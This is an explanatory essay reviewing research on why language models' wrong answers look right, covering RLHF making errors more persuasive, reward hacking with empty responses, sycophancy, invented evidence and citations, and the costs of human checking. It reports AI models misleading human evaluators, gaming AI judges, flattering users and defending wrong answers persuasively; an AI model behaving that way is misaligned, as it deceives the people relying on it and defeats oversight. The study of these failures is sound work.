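Wen and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether ordinary RLHF teaches a model to mislead people. They chose two tasks for which they had the correct answers. In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge which answer was correct. They had three minutes per question and could read the passage. In the programming task, from the APPS dataset, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide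 whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments. They trained another with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the evaluators, who mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

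RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but people approved their outputs more often. People also accepted more of the wrong outputs.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
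| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns show the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs that people judged to be correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the two rates cover the same questions. If training had only fixed the model's errors on easy questions, the rate on the remaining questions would not have changed.

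Each question in the reading task had only two possible answers, so a model that was wrong both before and after RLHF had chosen the same wrong answer. Only its argument could have become more convincing. Before RLHF, some arguments switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other, or relied on invented evidence that had little to do with the question. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent, and people found the invented evidence more believable. In one case, a made-up quotation full of economic statistics persuaded an evaluator.

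RLHF might have removed the obvious bug from some wrong programs and left a subtle one. Other programs became harder to judge without becoming any better. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set, and its clearer layout made the error easy to find. On average, wrong programs written after RLHF had more complicated structures and fewer separate functions.

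Wen and colleagues also trained models using the answer key as the reward. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than under training on approval. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the effect.

### What happened when the model could read the whole story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the reading experiments. During training, the code cut each story to about 482 tokens (words or word fragments), roughly a tenth of the average length. By GPT-4o's estimate, this made 86 to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward model did not see the story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The training therefore resembled the worked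 example in which the model cannot find the right answer. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model picked the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave both the model and the reward model the full story, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason step by step. With the general reward model, accuracy now rose along with reward during training, from 49% to 72%.

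This weakens the original finding, but Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so we don't know how people would judge the improved model's remaining errors. They also reran only one of the three experiments. In the programming experiment, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that evaluators found hard to read. Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information, since human evaluators often cannot read everything either. That is true of many real ratings, but raters usually have more information than a reward model that is given none of the story.

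The reading experiments are good evidence that training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing when neither the model nor the reward model can determine the truth. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens when the model has a fair chance of being right. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the effect is as large as reported.

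Experiments with AI judges also suggest that task difficulty matters. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with an AI judge as the only source of reward. The judges had reference answers, but some still accepted empty responses such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The researchers planted such responses in the model's earlier training data because it almost never produced them by itself. In 12 of 36 training runs, all on hard problems, the model began to earn rewards with an empty response instead of solving the problem.

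An empty response spread only if the model already produced it fairly often and the judge often accepted it. Lyu and colleagues multiplied these two rates and called the result *exposure*. For example, if 2% of a model's responses are a lone bracket and the judge accepts 60% of those, the exposure is 1.2%, the share of all responses that earn a reward this way. A response that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that makes up only 0.5% of the total has a lower exposure, 0.45%. In all 12 runs, the response with the highest exposure spread first. Lyu and colleagues could see the problem because they kept a separate answer checker that played no part in the training, whereas a developer without an answer key would see only that the reward was rising.

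### Training against errors that people miss

Even without human raters, training a model on correct answers could remove its obvious errors first and leave the ones that are harder for people to spot. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied this with models that answer questions about images.

One dataset contains 2,728 image-text items, 899 of which have no error. The rest are classified by how easily people spot the error. Five volunteers judged each item within 20 seconds. An error counted as obvious if at least four judged the item correctly (1,114 items). It counted as elusive if at most two did, or if three did but typically needed more than 12 seconds (715 items). For example, describing a cloudy sky as clear is an obvious error, while calling a boat wooden is an elusive one if the material is hard to make out in the picture.

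The researchers then trained three small open models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that matched the reference answers. The largest model's accuracy rose from 61% to 77%. It made 58% fewer mistakes on items with obvious errors but only 36% fewer on items with elusive ones, as one would expect if training fixes easy errors first.

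The alternative reward also penalises mistakes, more heavily on items that people find hard to judge. Each item's weight is 1 − *h*, where *h* is the share of volunteers who judged it correctly. A mistake on an item that all five volunteers judged correctly has a weight of 0 and adds no penalty. If only one of the five judged it correctly, the weight is 0.8. During training, the algorithm increases the penalty when the average weighted error is above a set threshold and reduces it when the average is below. With this reward, the largest model made 61% fewer mistakes than the original on the obvious items and 48% fewer on the elusive ones.

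To test whether people would notice the remaining errors, Pang and colleagues had three versions of this model describe images. They picked 100 sentences containing errors from each version and asked ten people whether each sentence matched its image.

| Version of the model | Accuracy on the dataset | Errors that people caught | Average time per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.7% | 70.0% | 12.4 seconds |
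| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 77.3% | 60.0% | 13.2 seconds |
| Extra penalty for hard-to-spot errors | 79.0% | 77.2% | 11.8 seconds |

People therefore became worse at catching the model's errors even though the training never used their approval, which makes leftover errors the more natural explanation. But each version of the model made different errors in different wording, so more convincing wording could also explain the result. Wen and colleagues' comparison can separate the two explanations because it uses the same questions and, in the reading task, the same wrong answers.

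It is also unclear whether ordinary training increased the number of errors that people miss. If errors in the descriptions fell in line with errors on the dataset, the number missed would have dropped from about 12 per 100 outputs to 9. But on a separate test of image descriptions, the share that mentioned an object not in the picture fell only from 29.6% to 28.8%. At those rates, people would miss about 9 such errors per 100 descriptions before training and 11 to 12 after. With the extra penalty, people would miss fewer errors than before training under both calculations, at about 5 and 6 per 100.

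The human test used only ten people and one model, so the exact detection rates could change with other raters or images. Setting the weight also requires knowing the right answer, because it depends on whether people judged an item wrongly. Developers can therefore use the method to make up for raters' blind spots on questions whose answers have been checked, but not to find errors on other questions.

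### Why guessing pays

Some errors persist because tests don't reward models for answering "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares these tests to an exam where a student gets no marks for leaving a question blank but might get some by guessing. Most tests of language models are scored the same way, with one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

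Suppose two models can both answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and their best guess on each of the other 40 has a 25% chance of being right. One model outputs "I don't know" for those 40 and scores 60, with no errors. The other guesses and scores about 70, with about 30 errors. Developers who choose between models by score will prefer the one that guesses.

A penalty for wrong answers reduces the incentive to guess. If a wrong answer loses *L* points and the model's best guess is right with probability *p*, guessing scores *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points on average. Abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With no penalty, guessing never lowers the expected score. With a one-point penalty, it raises the expected score only when *p* is above 50%, and with a three-point penalty, only when *p* is above 75%. In the example, a one-point penalty would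 reduce the guessing model's score to 40 and leave the cautious model at 60.

An updated version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, even though more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. The researchers also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time. Each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy scores, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

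Bad scoring is one reason models make things up. Another is that some facts follow no pattern, so models make errors even when their initial training text contains none, as Kalai and colleagues show mathematically. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, for example, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after initial training. Later training could teach it to say that it does not know, but tests that reward guessing discourage this. Human ratings can also discourage it, since people who are short of time tend to approve confident answers even when they are flawed, according to research that Wen and colleagues cite.

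Changing the reward changes how often models guess. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that gives full marks both for correct answers and for openly expressing uncertainty. After training with it, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in the PopQA dataset, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Wrong answers fell from roughly three quarters of all questions to 27%, though the model also gave somewhat fewer correct answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results when "I don't know" earns a moderate reward. Both methods need some way to tell right answers from wrong ones during training, so they are hardest to apply where ground truth is missing.

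### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false. If the designer writes that her clause is surely unenforceable, a sycophantic assistant will agree. She is unlikely to notice the error because she already believes it. A rater with the same belief would approve the answer, so training on ratings could plausibly produce sycophancy.

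Early evidence supported this explanation. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts Sharma and colleagues' finding that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

Newer work suggests that ratings encourage sycophancy less consistently than this implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

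In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. Before preference training, such models go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn from example prompts and responses. At the end of that stage, their sycophancy scores were at least 92% of their level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. It made two of the three models less likely to give up a correct answer when a user objected.

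Ratings may still have had an indirect influence. Larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning text. Yang and colleagues could not trace this effect because the developers do not publish their full training methods.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating different behaviours as one. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions, adding a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before some questions. Even models that had received only their initial training on text moved towards the claimed answer, and they moved further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. People's ratings cannot have caused this, because nobody had yet rated those models' answers.

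In another test, the researchers responded to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Models with only the initial training mostly kept their answers, but every version with later training gave up correct answers more often. When the objection named another option, most of these later versions were about as likely to drop firmly held answers as loosely held ones. The later training included supervised fine-tuning, so ratings may not have been the cause. Still, when a user questions an answer to check it, the assistant may back down whether or not it was right.

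## Why a wrong answer looks right

The freelance designer cannot check what her assistant wrote about the law, but she can see that the answer is clear and fairly long, expresses no doubt, gives reasons, links to two court decisions and does not contradict itself. People often judge an answer by such signs when they cannot judge its content.

A sign that an answer is right, such as a confident tone, is useful only if it appears more often on right answers than on wrong ones. If a share *r* of right answers and a share *w* of wrong answers have the sign, its presence multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *r*/*w*. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right, so the odds are 9 to 1. If 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones sound confident, a confident tone raises the odds to 9.5 to 1, and the chance that the answer is right goes from 90% to about 90.5%. Calculating *r*/*w* requires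 answers that someone has already checked, so a reader without ground truth has to guess it.

### How often current models are wrong

The best models still make many errors on hard factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, is 67, so it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%.

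Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is lowest for versions of Google's Gemini 4, at 4%. The rate is the share of incorrect answers among responses that are not correct, not among all responses. A model with a 4% rate that got 60 of 100 questions right would answer one or two of the other 40 incorrectly and decline or partly answer the rest. The current version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy for models, so error rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

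A newer model can make more errors than the one before it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. But error rates have fallen over the longer term. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that 4.8% of replies from GPT-5's reasoning version contained at least one major factual error, compared with 22.0% for the older o3. These were replies to ChatGPT users with web browsing switched on.

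Models also fail on questions that look too easy to get wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on elementary tasks, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models were right on 96 to 98% of single attempts. The test included only tasks that at least one model in a trial panel had failed, so these models probably do better on easy tasks in general. Still, a user who has seen a model solve a difficult problem may not think to check whether it counted correctly.

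### How well people tell right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that answers from three older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) were right. Each participant saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice questions from academic subjects or short trivia questions, along with a model's answer to each and, in most cases, an explanation.

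The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which users do not normally see. For a multiple-choice question, internal confidence was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated the models' accuracy, most clearly on the multiple-choice questions. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained information about correctness that the explanations did not convey to readers.

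The overestimate may partly reflect the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time. A participant who expected the models' usual accuracy would have guessed too high. The AUC is stronger evidence because it depends on how people rank the answers, not on how high their estimates are overall.

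Participants who answered multiple-choice questions chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to correct the model.

### Fluency and polish

A well-organised legal memo by a person is some evidence that they know the subject, because such a memo is hard to write without training. But a language model can write about an invented statute as smoothly as about a real one. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), the computer scientist Dan Klein calls these systems "plausibility engines" rather than truth engines.

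Fluency can still seem like a reliable sign of correctness to a regular user. If 95 of 100 answers are right and all 100 are fluent, nearly every fluent answer the user checks will be right. But the five wrong answers are just as fluent, so *r*/*w* is 1 and fluency does not help the user find them. A clear layout, which is another kind of polish, can make an error easier to see, as it did for one of the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

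There is less direct evidence on how much fluency sways people who use language models than there is for the other signs. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites psychological research in which superficial features of an explanation matter more to people who lack time or knowledge, but its own experiment did not vary fluency.

*It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on style, comes closest. It had 98 people judge whether 40 claims were true. Participants could ask for advice, which came in one of eight rhetorical patterns. One pattern stated the decisive evidence plainly. Others led the reader through it step by step, surrounded it with distracting detail, asked questions about it or added absurdities. In the absurd version, for example, noble gases were "generous" and kept up a "high-class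 stature" by being odourless.

Advice raised overall accuracy from 56% to 72%. But people preferred the version with distracting detail to all the others, although its effect on accuracy was not statistically significant. The absurd version looked untrustworthy to some participants, yet it raised accuracy significantly, probably because it still contained the correct facts. People also became more confident after every version of the advice, including the questions, which did not improve their accuracy.

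These comparisons are exploratory. Each pattern had its own five claims, so a pattern may have done well because its claims were easier to settle. This objection applies less to the rise in confidence because it occurred under all eight patterns.

### Length

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long versions typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest versions had about nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Each question appeared with every length, shown to different participants, so length did not indicate whether the answer was right.

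People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, which is not a reliable difference.

Outside an experiment, longer answers might be correct more often, for instance if a model writes more about subjects on which it has more training text. But a longer answer also usually makes more claims, which gives it more chances to be wrong. If each claim has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with five claims has no errors 95% of the time, and an answer with 30 claims only 74% of the time. A reader who needs every statement to be true should therefore be warier of the longer answer.

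### Stated confidence

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the opening of each explanation, which stated that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the answer. People's estimates followed this wording closely, even though the researchers had requested it and, in this experiment, it had nothing to do with the model's internal confidence.

The researchers simulated wording that matched the model's internal confidence by keeping only the judgements in which the two already happened to match. For example, they kept a "not sure" explanation if the model had assigned its answer a low probability. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, nobody used a system that worked this way.

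However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. A warning that an answer is doubtful does not help someone who does not know the subject find the right one. It could still help the designer, who can pay a lawyer before she signs.

A model's stated confidence can therefore be informative, but only to the extent that its wording matches its internal confidence, and in current models the match is imperfect. In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on coding requests that nobody could fulfil, such as requests to use something that does not exist. The three models with the lowest rates of making things up expressed some doubt in 29% of the cases where they did so, compared with only 4% for the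 two oldest models.

Even when a model hedges on 29% of its fabrications, most come without a warning. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and hedges on 29% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. It would give 71 wrong answers without a hedge and hedge on 45 right ones.

| | Hedged | Not hedged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 29 | 71 | 100 |
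| Share wrong | 39% | 7.7% | 10% |

A hedge raises the chance of an error from 10% to 39%, so it is a strong reason to check the answer. The absence of a hedge is weak reassurance, because the chance of an error only falls to 7.7%. These figures assume that the model hedges on 5% of its right answers. If it hedges on more of them, a hedge is weaker evidence of an error.

Challenging a model's answer does not reliably show how well founded it is. Yao and colleagues found that models may back down even when they are right. Models may also defend wrong answers. In a Harvard study described by Axios, a model used flattery and other persuasive techniques when consultants tried to expose its mistakes.

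### Explanations

An explanation seems to offer more than a confident tone, because a reader can examine the reasons. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues tested whether explanations help. With help from a fictional AI called Theta, each participant answered eight difficult yes/no or either/or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta was right on half the questions. It gave each answer alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

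The researchers had ChatGPT write the explanations by asking it why a given answer was correct, even when that answer was wrong. The table shows how often participants gave the same final answer as Theta.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
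| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

With nothing added, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This happened because the researchers used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible.

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Participants rated how well Theta had justified its answer on a seven-point scale, giving 5.52 to explanations of right answers and 5.51 to explanations of wrong ones. Explanations also made them much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, whether or not Theta was right. An explanation that sounds good is therefore poor evidence of correctness when a model can write an equally convincing one for the opposite answer.

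People often argue that explanations let users check AI outputs. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, tested when this is true. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from a list of five. A simple computer model suggested a profession, and about half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it.

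The researchers focused on 14 biographies that the model got wrong. They measured the difficulty of each by how much people disagreed about it without AI help. About 92% of people chose the same profession on the easiest, and about 47% did on the hardest.

On easy biographies, people who saw the highlights were less likely to accept the model's mistake. This benefit shrank and then disappeared as the biographies became harder. On the hardest ones, people with highlights accepted the mistake slightly more often than people without them. The change with difficulty was statistically significant for agreement with the model, but not for how often people chose the right profession, which was almost the same with and without highlights on the hardest biographies. The evidence that the benefit disappears is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reverses.

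Zhang and colleagues suggest that people need their own answer to compare with the model's. If a biography clearly describes a surgeon but the model suggests "professor", the highlights show the reader which misleading words produced the error. The same highlights look like evidence for "professor" to a reader who is unsure of the person's occupation.

Difficulty does not always hide errors, though, because some hard problems have answers that are easy to check. Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI when the mazes were harder. A large maze takes effort to solve, but anyone can test a proposed route by following it. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* argues that explanations improve reliance only when they let people verify the answer.

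Experts may be able to verify more. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 radiologists 20 patient cases each, with scans and a short description. Some worked without AI, and the others received one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

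Unlike most participants in the other experiments, these radiologists could check each step against the scan and their own training. Length alone does not explain the benefit, since a ranked list of five possible diagnoses was slightly longer on average and helped much less. But the step-by-step diagnoses were also more accurate, at 80% compared with 75%, so part of the 7.2-point benefit may come from better advice rather than from the explanation.

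An explanation makes an output checkable only when the reader has something independent to check it against. If an assistant tells a designer that a clause in her contract is unenforceable because it covers the whole country and lasts five years, she can confirm both facts by reading the contract. But the conclusion also depends on courts in her state refusing to enforce such clauses, which she cannot confirm. Checking the easy parts may even make her more confident about the part she cannot check.

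### Cited sources

Sources were the only addition in Kim and colleagues' experiment that helped both when the answer was right and when it was wrong. Compared with an answer alone, they raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. Some participants wrote that they had changed their answer because the sources contradicted Theta's answer. Others wrote that just having links made an answer more credible.

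Adding an explanation to the sources made people accept more right answers, but also more wrong ones. If the rates in the table held for a system of any accuracy, adding the explanation would lead to more correct decisions only when the system was right more than about 57% of the time. For a system that is right 95% of the time, it would give nearly six more correct decisions per 100 answers, but people would also accept slightly more errors, about 3.8 per 100 instead of 3.4. A developer who counts correct decisions would therefore add the explanation, while one who wants to prevent undetected errors might leave it out.

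The benefit of sources in this experiment depended on their quality. The sources were all real and relevant and mostly gave accurate information, so participants who opened one could often find the right answer. A link is of little use if the page does not support the statement. How often people open sources is a separate question.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Cited but Not Verified*. They had 14 models write research reports with citations on 130 questions, then retrieved the cited pages and used an AI judge to compare each page with the statement that cited it. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77% of the statements, depending on the model.

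A quick look at a citation shows whether the link works and whether the page is on topic, and the models did well on both. But as the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of statements that their citations supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 92% of the links still worked, and more than 92% of the pages were still on topic.

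An unsupported statement may still be true. The judge counted a statement as unsupported if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left it uncertain. Onweller and colleagues also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the source may not have been meant to cover them all.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two other tests. In one, pages supported 78 to 94% of the statements that cited them, and in the other, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The rate depends on the model, the questions and the method of counting, but in none of these tests could a reader safely assume that a citation supported its statement.

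Invented sources are now a small part of the problem. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) studied conversations donated by users of four chatbots and found that 1 to 2% of the cited web addresses were made up. More often, the evidence for a claim was on a different page from the one cited beside it. At least 15 to 20% of claims had no support in any page that the chatbot had cited or retrieved.

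In the same study, claims supported by the page cited beside them scored higher for factual accuracy than unsupported claims. For ChatGPT, the average scores were 3.47 and 2.84, respectively. A citation that supports its claim is therefore evidence that the claim is correct. But the link looks the same whether or not the page supports the claim, so a reader has to open the page to find out.

### Consistency within the answer

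A contradiction within an answer is one of the few signs of error that a reader can find without outside knowledge, because at least one of the conflicting statements must be false. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half.

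Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and none of the 12 for right answers did. Participants still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation, a single short paragraph, contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it did not. The researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier to get right.

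The absence of a contradiction is much weaker evidence. In the experiment, 9 of the 21 consistent explanations (43%) supported wrong answers, compared with 12 of all 24 (50%). An explanation can be consistent because it follows correctly from a false premise. For example, if the assistant applies the wrong state's law to the designer's contract, everything it writes afterwards may still fit together.

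A reader can also ask the same question again and compare the answers. Kelly and colleagues grouped their elementary tasks into sets of four close variants and estimated how often a model would get all four right four times in a row. The five best models were right on at least 96% of single attempts, but on average they would meet this stricter standard for only about 86% of the sets. Repeating a question can therefore reveal an occasional error, but not one that the model makes every time.

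## What checking costs, and when people skip it

The designer could read the two court decisions that her assistant linked to, or pay a lawyer to review its answer. Either would take time or money, and the answer may already be right. A check is worth making if

*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*,

where *c* is the cost of the check, *p* is the chance of an error as the user sees it, *d* is the chance that the check finds an error if there is one, and *L* is the loss from an error that nobody catches. The formula assumes that catching an error avoids the whole loss and that the check never raises a false alarm.

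Suppose a lawyer would charge the designer $400 and catch 90% of errors, and signing on wrong advice would cost her $10,000. Paying the lawyer is worthwhile if the designer thinks the answer has more than about a 4.4% chance of being wrong. If she does not have $400, she cannot get the answer checked, even if it is worthwhile.

### Fewer errors, but just as many unnoticed

Suppose an import firm uses an AI system to fill in 1,000 customs forms. An error that nobody catches costs the firm $500. Checking a form costs $10 in employee time and catches 80% of errors.

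If 10% of the forms are wrong, each check prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.8 × $500 = $40, so the firm checks every form. The employee finds 80 of the 100 errors and misses 20. The firm then switches to a better system that gets only 2% of forms wrong. Each check then prevents an expected loss of $8, which is less than the check costs, so the firm stops checking. It misses all 20 of the new system's errors.

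| | Errors | Missed | Cost of checking | Cost of missed errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% wrong, firm checks | 100 | 20 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 10% wrong, firm does not check | 100 | 100 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 2% wrong, firm checks | 20 | 4 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $12,000 |
| 2% wrong, firm does not check | 20 | 20 | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The new system makes a fifth as many errors, but the number of unnoticed errors stays the same. The firm is still right to stop checking, since checking would cost $10,000 and prevent only $8,000 in losses. Its total cost falls from $20,000 to $10,000, entirely because it no longer pays for checking.

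Improving accuracy can increase the number of unnoticed errors. Checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below *c*/(*dL*), which is 2.5% with these costs. At an error rate of 2.6%, the firm checks and misses about five errors. At 2.4%, it does not check and misses all 24, more than it missed when 10% of the forms were wrong.

The threshold depends on the cost of a check, so making checks cheaper can keep them worthwhile as systems improve. If a check cost $5, the firm would still check at an error rate of 2% and would miss only four errors. But quicker checks may miss more errors. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check AI-extracted facts against science news articles. People worked faster with a few retrieved passages than with the full article and were about as accurate, but those who got an AI-written explanation instead missed more errors.

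The firm could also check only the forms most likely to be wrong. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 forms carry a warning sign, such as a hedge in the output, and 11 of these are wrong, compared with 9 of the other 900. Checking those 100 would cost $1,000 and leave about 11 unnoticed errors instead of 20.

### When skipping a check is a mistake

The firm's decision to stop checking was sound because it knew the error rate and paid for the errors itself. If the manager believes that 2% of the forms are wrong when 10% are, the firm skips the checks and misses 100 errors, which costs $50,000, compared with $20,000 if it had checked. Users can easily make this mistake, since people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments overestimated how often language models were right.

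A user who knows the error rate may still check too little if other people bear the loss. Suppose the firm's customers pay $400 of every $500 loss. At an error rate of 10%, a check saves the firm only $8 and costs it $10, so the firm has no financial reason to check, even though each check would save the firm and its customers a combined $40. Without the checks, 80 more errors go unnoticed, and the customers lose another $32,000.

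Checking is also harder for some users than for others. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, some of whom described slow connections and mobile data so expensive that using AI was not always worth it. Under these conditions, loading several web pages to check an answer takes even more time and money.

Among respondents who had trouble with unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified outputs, compared with 80.8% of the others. This fits the formula, because people who have seen errors should expect more of them. The formula also predicts less checking where connections are poor, but the survey found little or no such relationship. Because the survey relied on self-reported habits, it is weak evidence for or against the formula.

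### What people do when they can check

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Bassignana and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people could check an AI assistant's answers by watching a video. The 917 participants answered three rounds of three questions about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the Titan submarine disaster. Everyone had access to videos that contained the answers. The videos lasted less than a minute for some participants and one to five minutes for others.

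One group had only the videos, while the others could also ask an assistant that had processed them. For some of those with an assistant, it answered correctly in the first two rounds and then, without warning, gave plausible false answers in the third. The table shows how much less accurate these participants were in that round than the video-only group.

| | Short videos | Long videos |
|---|---|---|
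| Had watched the relevant part | 9.4 points lower | 5.1 points lower |
| Had not watched it | 29.1 points lower | 32.5 points lower |

When participants had not watched the relevant part, about 20% of their answers were right, but they were only slightly less confident. Their confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 whether they had no assistant, a helpful one or a false one.

People checked less when checking took longer. In the round with false answers, they answered 45% of questions about short videos without watching the relevant part, and 60% of questions about long ones. Two rounds of correct answers had also given them reason to expect more. But a minority became suspicious. With short videos, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part for 7.9% of answers when the assistant was helpful, and for 15.7% when it gave false answers.

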